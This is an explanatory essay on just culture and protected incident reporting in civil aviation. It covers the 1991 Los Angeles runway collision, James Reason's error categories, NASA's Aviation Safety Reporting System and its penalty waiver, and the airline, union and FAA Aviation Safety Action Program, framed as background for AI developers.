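# Just culture and open reporting in aviation and nuclear power, and what carries over to AI developers

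## Error, blame and the idea of a just culture

Just culture is an arrangement in which an organisation does not punish honest errors but does punish gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. It exists because people who operate a hazardous technology are usually the first to find its faults, often by making a mistake themselves, and they tend to keep quiet if they could lose a licence or a job by talking. Civil aviation began building protections for such people in the 1970s. Nuclear power achieved a similar result in a different way. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the question of how to treat people who report their mistakes.

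### The Los Angeles collision

On the evening of 1 February 1991 a controller in the tower at Los Angeles International Airport cleared a USAir Boeing 737 to land on a runway where a small SkyWest turboprop stood waiting for permission to take off. She had sent the turboprop there herself, 69 seconds earlier. All 12 people aboard it died, as did 22 aboard the 737. (Kyra Dempsey, an aviation writer who retold the accident in the magazine Asterisk, puts the total at 35, one more than the official count.)

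*Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the events that led to the collision. While the SkyWest crew held on the runway, the controller was trying to get a third aircraft across it, but that aircraft's crew had accidentally left her radio frequency. She called them repeatedly and, the investigators concluded, forgot the SkyWest plane. At 18:05:53 she cleared the 737 to land. Fifteen seconds later another crew reported ready for takeoff. She didn't have the paper strip that tower controllers used to track their flight because a colleague had misfiled it at another desk, so she joined a search for it when she should have been scanning the runway.

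An inquiry meant only to find someone to blame could have stopped there, but the investigators went on to examine the tower's procedures. National standards required the ground controller, who directs taxiing aircraft, to mark each strip with the assigned runway. Managers at Los Angeles had dropped that step to lighten the ground controller's workload, and strips went straight to the local controller, who handles the runways. The change removed a second check on where each aircraft was. Evaluators from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspected the tower in July 1989 and again in February 1990, and missed the gap both times.

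The NTSB put management failures first in its statement of probable cause. It found that the tower's managers had failed to provide redundancy comparable to the national standards, and that the FAA's air traffic service had failed to direct and oversee those managers. It said these failures "ultimately led to" the controller's loss of awareness. It listed the FAA's weak quality assurance as a contributing cause.

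Some evidence suggests that she was not simply an average controller on a bad night. Six weeks before the accident, her supervisor had watched her work and recorded that she lost awareness of aircraft separation and misidentified an aircraft. Both problems recurred on the night of the accident. That record could be used to blame her, but the NTSB treated it as another failed safeguard. The supervisor had discussed the points with her but arranged no further remedy, and he testified that he was not fully clear what the form's critical indicators meant. The ground radar, which is first in Asterisk's list of causes, was out of service. The investigators thought a working radar probably would not have prevented the collision, because a controller who has forgotten an aircraft has no reason to look for it on a screen.

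After colleagues relieved her, the controller voluntarily went back to the tower and told her supervisor which aircraft she believed the 737 had hit. She later testified. According to Dempsey in Asterisk, nobody punished or charged her, and she turned down a chance to return to the job.

### Who investigates, and what for

Operators, meaning airlines, airports and air traffic services, run the system. A regulator writes the rules, licenses people and companies, and can fine them or suspend a licence. In the United States the FAA does this and also runs the control towers, so in Los Angeles it was overseeing itself. The investigator, the NTSB, is independent of both operators and regulator. It finds causes and makes recommendations, which the FAA may decline, but it issues no licences and runs no towers. From 1988 it urged the FAA to set up quality assurance for air traffic control that was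 independent of the air traffic service. The FAA kept the main responsibility in an office within that service. In the NTSB's view, that office was in effect evaluating itself.

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. The country where an accident happens investigates it. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. Clause 3.1 of ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001) makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Police, courts and employers can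 still pursue blame separately. Clause 3.1 doesn't settle how far the investigation's records should be kept from prosecutors, which is a separate legal matter.

Annex 13 also defines an accident as an event that causes death, serious injury or major damage, and an incident as one that endangers safety without doing so. A near miss is an incident that almost became an accident. ICAO's nearest term is "serious incident", which it notes differs from an accident only in the result. This similarity is much of the reason for collecting reports. If only luck separates a near miss from an accident, the near miss provides nearly the same information, and the people who know about it are alive to report it.

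### Kinds of error, and where they come from

Much of the vocabulary comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) set out the scheme in a form that managers could use.

- A **slip** is an action that comes out differently from what the person meant, such as pressing the wrong one of two buttons.
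- A **lapse** is a failure of memory. The Los Angeles controller's forgetting of the SkyWest was a lapse.
- A **mistake** is an action that goes as planned when the plan was wrong for the situation.
- A **violation** is a knowing departure from a rule or safe procedure, usually with no wish to cause harm.

These categories are less clear in practice. British Airways once asked its pilots to classify their own errors as slips or mistakes. As Reason recounts, the pilots did not understand the distinctions well enough for analysts to trust their answers, and in 1995 the airline switched to open questions and had trained analysts classify the errors.

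A second distinction, drawn in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), is between two ways of explaining accidents. The "person approach" attributes them to forgetfulness, carelessness or weak character. The "system approach" treats error as something to expect even in the best organisations and focuses on the conditions that provoke it. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses in design, procedures, staffing or management that can go unnoticed for years until they combine with an active failure. They result from decisions that designers, procedure writers and senior managers may have made for sensible reasons, such as sparing the ground controller some paperwork in Los Angeles.

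The distinction between active failures and latent conditions matters for prevention because nobody can foresee exactly which slip will come next, but people can find and repair a latent condition before anything happens. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one by one but which keep coming until someone drains the swamp.

His best-known picture is the "Swiss cheese" model. Several layers of defence stand between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are made of people or procedures. Each layer is a slice with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, and an accident happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. In Los Angeles, the strip procedure and the supervisor's appraisal were two missing layers. The 737 crew's eyesight was a third.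 When investigators later parked an identical turboprop on the runway at night, observers in an approaching cockpit had trouble telling its lights from the runway's.

The Swiss cheese diagram is popular enough to invite suspicion. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper that questions the metaphor, repeats one expert's memory of six conference speakers in a row showing it. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* raises a more substantive worry. It classes Swiss cheese with chain-of-event models and warns that an investigator's model shapes what the investigation finds. Someone who expects failed barriers will find them, and may overlook an accident in which every part worked as designed but the parts interacted badly. The diagram also presents people mainly as weaknesses in a system's defences. *Safety management systems book 6 human factors* (2021), from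 Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, describes a more recent emphasis on what people contribute when they adapt to storms and mechanical emergencies. Reason had already counted human adjustment among a system's most important safeguards. Crew resource management trains crews to use everyone's knowledge and to speak up when something looks wrong, including to the captain. The NTSB had already asked the FAA to require it of airlines, and repeated the request after the Los Angeles accident.

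### Why "just" and not "no-blame"

If latent conditions are the better target, somebody has to find them, and the people best placed to do so are those who trip over them. Reason built his account of safety culture on this dependence. Managers need current knowledge of how the system is really running, which he called an informed culture and treated as nearly the same thing as a safety culture. It has four components:

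- In a **reporting culture** people are willing to report their own errors and near misses.
- In a **just culture** people trust that they can do so, and know where the line runs between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.
- In a **flexible culture** control passes to the experts on the spot in an emergency, whatever their rank, and returns to the hierarchy afterwards.
- In a **learning culture** the organisation draws the right conclusions from its information and carries out the reforms they call for.

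Each is of limited use alone. The Los Angeles supervisor's appraisal was accurate but led to almost nothing, which was a failure of learning rather than reporting.

Reason rejected "no-blame" both as a name and as a policy. A small share of unsafe acts are egregious, such as sabotage, working under the influence of drugs, or reckless disregard of procedures. An amnesty covering those acts would go against natural justice and lack credibility with the workforce, who know which colleagues are dangerous. The name is also a promise that no airline could keep if it found a pilot drunk. Reason rejected the opposite extreme just as firmly. In the 1978 British case *Alidair v. Taylor*, Lord Denning held that in some highly skilled jobs a single failure to meet the standard could justify dismissal. Reason replied that every pilot falls short at some point, so applying the rule consistently would mean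 dismissing them all.

Reason reported that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were judged blameless. That figure depends on how each case was judged, but if it is roughly right, a policy of punishing errors threatens about nine blameless people for every one at fault.

Whether other industries can adopt this arrangement depends partly on what culture is, which is disputed. Many academics regard culture as something an organisation *is*. On this view it grows out of members' shared values, and managers can hardly change it on purpose. Reason sided with those who regard it as something an organisation *has*, consisting largely of practices that managers can introduce. On his view, an organisation new to safety culture can acquire one by adopting the right practices and keeping at them. If the first view is right, a company could copy every form and procedure and its staff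 could still keep quiet about errors.

### What fear costs

Fear of punishment first harms the investigation of an accident, because witnesses may change their accounts. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel in flight and glided to a landing in Manitoba. The captain had broken the rules by taking off without working fuel gauges. He testified that maintenance staff had told him the aircraft was cleared to fly that way, but everyone else present denied it. The judge running the inquiry could recommend prosecution, and Dempsey, writing in Asterisk, suspects that this shaped the captain's story. The inquiry never established why he took off.

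The larger loss is the reports that people never file. Dekker and Laursen (2007) describe a consensus that fear of retribution, from a boss or an outside agency, makes people less willing to report. They add that reporting increased greatly in every system that became confidential.

A small calculation shows why the reporting rate matters so much. Suppose a hazard, say a confusing taxiway sign, produces 200 incidents before it produces an accident, and suppose analysts need three reports before they notice a pattern. Let *p* be the chance that someone reports any given incident. If people report independently of one another, the number of reports follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least three is

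1 − [(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ + 200*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁸].

The three terms in the bracket are the chances of exactly zero, one and two reports.

| Share of incidents reported | Expected reports before the accident | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | about 32% |
| 2% | 4 | about 76% |
| 5% | 10 | over 99% |

If people report 1% of incidents, the third report arrives, on average, after 300 incidents, which is too late. If they report 5%, it arrives after 60. The gain comes from raising a very low reporting rate to a low one, so reporting doesn't need to be close to complete.

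The numbers are invented, and the assumption most likely to be wrong is that incidents are reported independently of one another. People who report incidents talk to each other. Reason quotes two managers of reporting schemes who warned that disciplining a single reporter could stop others from reporting. Suppose staff at half of all airports report 10% of incidents, and staff at the other half, where managers once punished someone, report none. The average is still 5%, but a hazard confined to one airport now has only about an even chance of being reported.

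### A short timeline

Protected reporting began in the 1970s, before just culture had a name or a theory. Those arrived in the 1990s, and most of the law came after 2000. The preventive purpose of Annex 13 also seems to be later than 1951, the date Dempsey gives in Asterisk. ICAO adopted the annex in that year, but its own table of amendments first lists the objective of an investigation under a 1975 revision.

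- **1975–76:** ICAO adopts the revision on the objective of investigations, and it takes effect in August 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential US scheme run by the space agency NASA and funded by the FAA, opens the same year.
- **1979:** US utilities found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members and share operating experience.
- **1988:** The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes a report that sets out the concept of safety culture in detail.
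- **1990:** British Airways starts its internal safety reporting scheme.
- **1994:** ICAO adds a provision on keeping proceedings about blame separate from accident investigations.
- **1997:** Reason publishes his account of just culture as a component of safety culture.
- **2001:** ICAO adds provisions on voluntary, non-punitive incident reporting to Annex 13. Denmark passes a law protecting people who report aviation incidents.
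- **2010–14:** The European Union adopts regulations on accident investigation (2010) and on incident reporting (2014), the second with a legal definition of just culture. ICAO brings its safety management rules together in a new Annex 19 (2013).
- **2024:** The 13th edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) keeps prevention as the sole objective.
- **2026:** ASRS reaches its fiftieth year.

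## Confidential reports to a neutral agency

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, misread their approach chart and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. NTSB investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the ground.

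Accounts of that earlier flight differ. According to *Early Warning*, a study of confidential reporting systems, the United crew had good weather, saw the mountain and realised that they had misread the chart. According to NASA's retrospective, *ASRS*, they were flying at night and discovered the mistake only after landing. The crew reported it to an internal programme that United had recently started, and United sent a cautionary notice to all its pilots, but the warning reached no other airline. Finlayson and Ims (1983), in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, a study of whether US nuclear plants could copy aviation's scheme, write that United also told the FAA.

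The United pilots were not afraid to report, but their report went no further because nobody was responsible for passing it to other airlines. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the NTSB recommended that the FAA set up an incident reporting system. Fear then became the obstacle, because the FAA had tried to collect such reports before and pilots had stopped sending them.

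### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft, with a promise of immunity. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a legal history of these programmes, recounts that the FAA withdrew the promise after about a year. Reports fell so sharply that those that still came in were of no use, and the FAA ended the scheme. Contributors also believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted their data. Finlayson and Ims write that pilots never had much confidence in the immunity. In the early 1970s a task force of senior pilots, appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, concluded that a voluntary scheme would need anonymity and possibly immunity too.

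After the TWA crash the FAA tried again and opened the Aviation Safety Reporting Program on 30 April 1975. In its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency promised not to discipline anyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. The promise did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the form went to an office at FAA headquarters, and anyone who wanted anonymity had to tick a box requesting it "to the extent permitted by law". Pilots were to send signed accounts of their own violations to the agency that could suspend their licences. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme.

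The FAA turned to NASA, and the two agencies signed an agreement on 15 August 1975. NASA could not fine anyone or suspend a licence. It also wanted the data, because scientists at its Ames Research Center in California were studying human error in aviation. The FAA then asked the main pilots' and controllers' organisations for their support, and they agreed to recommend the scheme after the FAA made some small changes, such as removing airline names from the database. NASA formed an advisory committee from across the industry to check that reporters' identities stayed secret. NASA also hired Battelle, a research contractor, to do most of the daily work. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

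The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), the circular for the new arrangement, kept nearly the same waiver as the year before. The change in the number of reports is therefore a rough test of how much it matters who receives them. Eisenbraun writes that the number rose about tenfold when NASA's programme began. The test is rough because the pilots' and controllers' organisations had also gone from opposing the scheme to recommending it, though in large part because of NASA's arrival.

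### The path of a report

The reporter fills in a single form, originally a prepaid sheet and now also available online. A strip at the top has spaces for a name, address and telephone numbers. Below it are boxes to tick for details such as weather, aircraft type and phase of flight, followed by space to describe what happened. Finlayson and Ims describe how completed forms were handled in the early 1980s, and William Reynard, who directed ASRS, explains the reasons for that process in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*.

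1. **Screening.** A NASA lawyer who knows aviation reads the report for signs of a crime or an accident. Crimes go to the Department of Justice and accidents to the NTSB, with the reporter's name attached, because ASRS staff are not above the law and cannot withhold such information. NASA tells the reporter that it has passed the report on. The lawyer does not look for breaches of aviation regulations, since pilots and controllers would stop writing if he did.
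2. **Urgent hazards.** NASA also checks whether the report describes an immediate danger. If so, an analyst takes it ahead of the others.
3. **Expert reading.** The analysts specialise in airline flying, private flying or air traffic control. Many of the early ones were retired professional pilots, who could follow a colleague's account and see what was missing from it.
4. **Call-back.** If something is unclear, the analyst telephones the reporter. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those people. This step is the reason for asking for a name, because nobody can put a question to the writer of an anonymous letter.
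5. **De-identification.** The analyst removes the strip and deletes anything else that could show who was involved, including company names. NASA stamps the strip with the date, posts it back and keeps no copy. From then on NASA has no name to disclose, and the reporter has proof of filing to show if the FAA opens a case.
6. **Coding.** The analyst writes a synopsis and codes the factors that made the event possible, along with the "recovery" factors that kept it from becoming an accident. A second analyst checks the work. Staff destroy the original form and keep the reporter's de-identified words in the database.

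Coding the reports matters because most look minor when read alone. Cheaney and Billings, in *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, trace part of the design to epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations. Epidemiologists look for causes across many cases, and ASRS analysts look for contributing factors across many events. Reynard admitted that his staff could not define a trivial report, since any report might belong to a pattern.

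ASRS sends an alert bulletin to whoever is in a position to fix a hazard, often the FAA or an airport manager. In the early years analysts issued a bulletin only if the report was credible, the danger did not come from negligence and a fix was technically feasible. Bulletins in 1979 led one major airport to resurface a runway that was slippery when wet, and others to correct charts and repaint markings.

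One early case closely resembled TWA 514. On a moonless night, a pilot approaching Las Vegas received permission to descend to 3,500 feet and then a heading. He became uneasy about the ground below and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before somebody told him it was 4,800 feet. After landing, he learned that under visual rules he was responsible for avoiding the terrain, even while following a controller's headings. His was the second such report from Las Vegas. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedures there. The United crew's warning in 1974 had also reached the FAA, but it came as one airline's report, with no second case alongside it and no staff whose job was to follow it up.

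ASRS returns the strip to the reporter with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest issue of *Callback*, a monthly newsletter of lessons from recent reports. According to *Flying*, the newsletter first appeared in July 1979 and was named after the analysts' telephone calls. Reynard thought that most reporters would stop reporting if they saw nothing come of their effort.

### The waiver of penalty

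Reynard distinguished two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, against anyone in an enforcement case. "Transactional immunity", the waiver of penalty, spares the reporter a fine or suspension even if the FAA learned of the violation from someone else. Use immunity leaves a pilot no worse off with the FAA for reporting, while the waiver makes a pilot who reports better off than one who keeps quiet.

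The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that he or she filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of the date when he or she knew of it or should have known.

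The FAA can still find that the pilot committed a violation. That finding counts under the five-year condition, so a pilot can file any number of reports but use the waiver only about once every five years.

These terms are narrower than the original ones, and the change followed a public dispute. In March 1979, FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. He argued that the waiver was crippling enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 actions against airline pilots and had been unable to take another 116 because of the waiver. He complained that at least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He added that his regional directors had learned nothing significant from ASRS.

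Pilots' and controllers' organisations objected, and so did John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA. At the time, the FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an incident, and if it missed the deadline, the waiver applied automatically. Burton found that about 28% of the lost cases were lost because the FAA had not asked in time. A check by ASRS managers suggested that few reporters were escaping punishment. Of about 3,300 FAA queries, only 175 concerned an incident that someone had reported, and in 21 of those the waiver did not apply.

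Bond's complaint still had some merit. By his figures, the waiver stopped about a quarter of the possible cases against airline pilots. Some of those pilots may have reported nothing themselves, because a report from anyone involved protected them all. The compromise in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) addressed that complaint while keeping a waiver for people who did report. The FAA also wrote use immunity, which had previously rested on a promise, into its regulations.

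| | From April 1976 | From July 1979 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who escapes the penalty | Everyone involved, if anyone files | Only a person who files | Only a person who files |
| Time to file | 5 days | 10 days | 10 days, counted if necessary from when the person knew or should have known |
| Earlier violations | No effect | None since the programme began in 1975 | None in the previous 5 years |
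| Reckless or wilful acts | FAA may act on independent evidence | No waiver | No waiver |
| Finding of a violation | FAA drops the case | FAA may still make one | FAA may still make one |
| Proof of filing | FAA asks NASA | Reporter shows the strip | Reporter shows the strip |

Under the original condition on earlier violations, a single finding disqualified a pilot permanently. The FAA had shortened the disqualification to five years by early 1983, when Finlayson and Ims listed the terms, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1985) kept that limit.

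Reynard, who ran the system under the narrower terms, thought the 1979 changes had probably saved it. He believed that a regulator under pressure to enforce its rules would eventually have ended both the broad waiver and the reporting scheme. He could imagine a scheme succeeding without any waiver, but not without use immunity.

### Numbers and secrecy

Critics of the 1979 changes expected reports to all but stop. The totals that the FAA and NASA published at various dates allow a rough check of that prediction.

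| Date | Reports since 1976 | Average per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| June 1979 | 17,000 | 5,400 |
| About the end of 1982 | 32,000 | 4,300 |
| Early 1985 | 42,000 | 4,800 |
| About 1995 | 297,000 | 25,000 |
| Early 2001 | 500,000 | 35,000 |

Yearly averages, estimated from rounded totals, fell by perhaps a fifth after the waiver narrowed. The waiver may not be the only cause, because controllers had written a large share of the early reports, and in August 1981 the US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Intake in the following decade was several times higher, even under the narrower terms. By about 2002 the total had passed 558,000 reports.

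The designers of ASRS had expected about 2,000 reports a year. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counted 1,464 in the first quarter alone, of which 1,407 contained information relevant to safety. In the early 1980s the system cost about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $300 a report.

ASRS's advisory committee reviewed the system in 1982 and judged 97.7% of a sample of 353 reports clearly relevant to aviation safety. This is a modest test, because a relevant report can still be mistaken or add nothing new, and the committee helped to guide the system it was reviewing. The committee also sent questionnaires to people who received ASRS publications or had asked for data. The large majority of those who received the publications replied that they could not get the information elsewhere, and some readers had used it to correct problems in their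 own operations. Other evidence is needed to judge whether ASRS reduces accidents.

The scheme has a strong record of keeping names secret. In 1979 the FAA reported no breach of confidentiality among the first 17,000 reports. In 1985 it reported none among 42,000, and as of 2021 it reported none under NASA's management. The FAA is one of the agencies that run the scheme, and its statements would not include a leak that nobody noticed. But a pilot could have lost his licence if his name leaked, so the pilots' organisations on the advisory committee had strong reason to complain about any leak. NASA also reduces the risk by keeping most names for only a few days.

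### What the reports cannot tell

ASRS reports don't measure how often something happens. NASA warns in *ASRS* that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, although people sometimes treat them as one. If reports of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude double in a year, pilots may be straying twice as often, or they may have read about the problem in *Callback* and started to report it.

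Some groups also report far more than others. Of the first 14,000 or so reports, 47.5% came from pilots and 44.5% from controllers. By 1997 most came from pilots. One possible reason is that the waiver in the FAA's circulars has not applied to controllers since 1979. The agency covers them under separate rules and now also under their own reporting programme. Few of the early reports came from amateur pilots. Most reports from outside the airlines and the military came from professionals flying sophisticated aircraft on instruments, so ASRS received less information about the weather problems amateurs faced.

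The waiver distorts the sample. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association tells its members in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file to qualify for it. That gives them a stronger reason to report an event in which they may have broken a rule in front of a witness than a badly designed procedure that has not yet caused a mistake. In the late 1970s, only about 3% of reports concerned matters that the FAA was pursuing. This doesn't show how many people filed for protection, because a pilot has to file before knowing whether the FAA will act.

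Each record is one person's account, and analysts are not allowed to check it with anyone else. The rule protects the reporter, because a call to the co-pilot or the airline would reveal that somebody had written in. Alert bulletins therefore describe alleged hazards, and the recipients have to find out whether they are real.

Mandatory reporting avoids some of these problems, but Reynard expected it to collect more reports that were shallower, from people unsure how the authorities would use them. Charles Billings, one of the NASA founders of ASRS, did not favour mandatory reporting either, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. The United Kingdom uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines, crews, engineers and controllers must report listed kinds of occurrence to the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator. Anyone who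 would rather not go to the regulator or an employer can write to the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), which an independent charity runs. The United States also has mandatory reporting, and filing with ASRS does not exempt anyone from it.

NASA can tell people about a hazard but cannot order them to fix it. In the first quarter ASRS sent 130 alert bulletins. The FAA and other recipients answered 108 and were taking action on 70, a little over half of those sent. Some of the rest may have described hazards that turned out not to exist. Three years later the advisory committee praised the system's benefits but conceded that it had not yet caused significant changes in US aviation organisations.

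Billings regarded this lack of power as necessary. Somebody has to weigh the cost of repairs against other uses of the money, and he thought that a reporting system which took part in those arguments would lose its credibility. The drawback is that the people who read the reports cannot act on them. Airlines, unions and the FAA later tried to address this with the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which they review employees' reports together.

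## Reports shared between airlines, unions and the regulator

Nobody can trace a de-identified ASRS report back to its crew or airline. If an airline's checklist keeps confusing its crews, the airline cannot pick out their reports in the national database, ask the pilots what went wrong or give them more training. The FAA-funded study *Fast Pragmatic Safety Decisions* (Ganter, Dean and Cloer, 2000) describes this as the main limit of ASRS, because the people best placed to fix a problem might not hear of it in time.

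In 1994 American Airlines started a different scheme with its pilots' union and the FAA. Pilots reported to the airline within 24 hours, and a representative from each of the three parties met to discuss the reports and agree on what to do. Taking part required more trust than writing to NASA, because a pilot's employer and the agency that could suspend his licence would both be discussing his mistake. They were also the people who could rewrite a procedure or arrange training. According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, the agency first published general guidance for such schemes on 8 January 1997. These schemes became the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP).

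Ganter and colleagues sat in on the weekly meetings in Fort Worth, Texas, where representatives of the airline, the union and the FAA worked through binders of de-identified reports. "Fact finders" helped by leaving the room to phone anyone who might know, for example, why mechanics had changed an engine. The representatives argued when, for instance, the union's thought the others were blaming a pilot unfairly, or the FAA's found a rule clear that the others found ambiguous. When all three agreed on a case, they tore its page out of their binders to be shredded.

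American's scheme handled about 17,000 events between 1994 and 1999, or roughly 3,000 a year. The participants believed that fewer than 1% would otherwise have been discovered, but that was a guess by people who were committed to the scheme. The airline based eight of its nine human factors training scenarios on the reports, which is better evidence that they reached someone who could use them.

Other operators followed slowly at first. In January 2009, 73 airlines took part. By March 2025 the FAA listed 262 operators with 767 programmes, an average of about three each, because a programme usually covers one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics. The list is no longer confined to airlines, and the FAA's *Active ASAP Participants* (2023) includes the Mayo Clinic, a motor-racing team and two entries that look like test records. The totals are hard to reconcile. The FAA's *Aviation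 Safety Action Program* (2023), a notice to operators, gave a figure of more than 1,190 active programmes two years before the count of 767.

### How a report becomes a correction

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the fourth version of advisory circular 120-66, sets out the current terms. An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) begins with a written agreement between the company, the FAA and usually a union, which names the employees covered. Any party can leave at any time for any reason, but reports already in progress keep their protection.

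An employee sends a report to the company's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) manager, who passes it to an event review committee of a company manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. Since 2018, US law has presumed that a report qualifies for the program unless the committee later rejects it. Freeze writes in *ALPA at 90*, a history by the Air Line Pilots Association, that the union campaigned for this because some airlines had waited for the committee to meet before acting on a report, which could delay a safety fix by weeks.

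The committee has to reach consensus on whether a report qualifies and on what to do about it. Members don't all have to think a decision is the best one, but each must be able to accept it. In the circular, the FAA asks members' superiors not to overrule them and warns that the programme will fail otherwise. Reporters have most to lose when a report involves a possible violation, or someone's medical fitness or qualifications, and if the committee cannot agree on one of these matters, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

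The committee must exclude reports of reckless or intentional violations, apart from some rule-breaking in an emergency, and reports of events outside the employee's job. It must also exclude reports involving what the FAA calls the "Big Five": crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. It may exclude a report of a repeat violation if the employee has already had help to correct the earlier one. The reason for exclusion determines how far the FAA and the employer can use what the employee wrote.

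| Committee's decision | What the FAA may do | What the employer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the report | Takes no action against the reporter | May not discipline on the basis of the report, but may act on information it obtained independently |
| Excludes it under the Big Five | May use the whole report as evidence and refer it to the police | May use the report for discipline |
| Excludes it for another reason | May start its own investigation from basic facts, such as the date, flight number and apparent violation | Same limits as for an accepted report |

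Even after accepting a report, the committee may ask the employee who sent it to complete training, counselling or a re-examination. If the employee does not complete it satisfactorily, the committee excludes the report and refers the case to the FAA. The company should keep these measures out of the employee's personnel file. The committee can also recommend changes to the company's procedures. The company may refuse, but the ASAP manager has to record why.

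A report may implicate a colleague who has not filed one, such as the other pilot. The committee can invite that person to report on the same terms, and the FAA may investigate if they do not. ASRS analysts, by contrast, are not allowed even to telephone the other pilot.

Many ASAP reports describe something that no one outside the cockpit noticed. The FAA calls a report "sole-source" when all the evidence of the event comes from that report, and the committee cannot reject such a report for being late. Until 1 October 2015, if the FAA had other evidence of the event in an accepted report, such as a controller's complaint, it sent the reporter a warning notice or letter of correction. It closed accepted sole-source reports without action.

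### Disputes over discipline and amnesty

The employer's right to act on independent information caused more trouble. Delta's pilots left ASAP in December 2006. Their union objected to the airline interviewing pilots who had reported and having instructors test their flying in check rides. Pilots at American, Comair and US Airways also withdrew. At American, the airline and the union could not agree on when the airline could discipline a pilot for an event it had learned about from another source. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes these disputes. Delta's programme resumed in January 2009 and US Airways' soon after. When American's followed in March, the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) welcomed back "the last big program". The disputes were mainly between pilots and their employers, so a regulator's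 promise not to punish would not have settled them.

The auditors, however, thought that some participants had come to regard ASAP as an amnesty and objected even to extra training. In the FAA's annual reviews, 50% of respondents reported this perception in 2005, 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007. The samples were very small, with only 12 participants in the 2006 survey.

A death in El Paso, Texas, had prompted the audit. On 16 January 2006 a contract mechanic died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran up the engine. The pilots filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. The FAA sent them letters of warning and recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline. The NTSB later found that the airline had trained contract mechanics poorly and that the airport had failed to publicise a ban on running engines above idle near the terminal. Those findings support the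 committee's decision not to focus on the pilots. But an FAA inspector thought the pilots had been reckless and complained to the auditors. The FAA's member of the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, obtained a copy of the complaint and gave it to the airline and the union.

The DOT Office of Inspector General wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP, as NASA does from ASRS, because federal investigators would learn about them anyway. The FAA replied that crews might be more candid in an ASAP report than with investigators, and that a committee could act before an investigation ended. The two sides were arguing about different things, since a crew can conceal what it was thinking even when nobody could conceal the accident itself, as with a fatal one. The 2020 circular still does not list accidents as a ground for exclusion.

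The audit also questioned whether ASAP led to enough corrections. One airline received 310 reports in a quarter and identified three safety improvements. Others reported missed checklists and departures from assigned altitude quarter after quarter. The auditors took this as a sign that corrections had failed, but an airline making thousands of flights will keep having altitude deviations even if it halves their number. The FAA could not tell whether the corrections had worked either, because its inspectors' summaries gave the number of reports but seldom their content.

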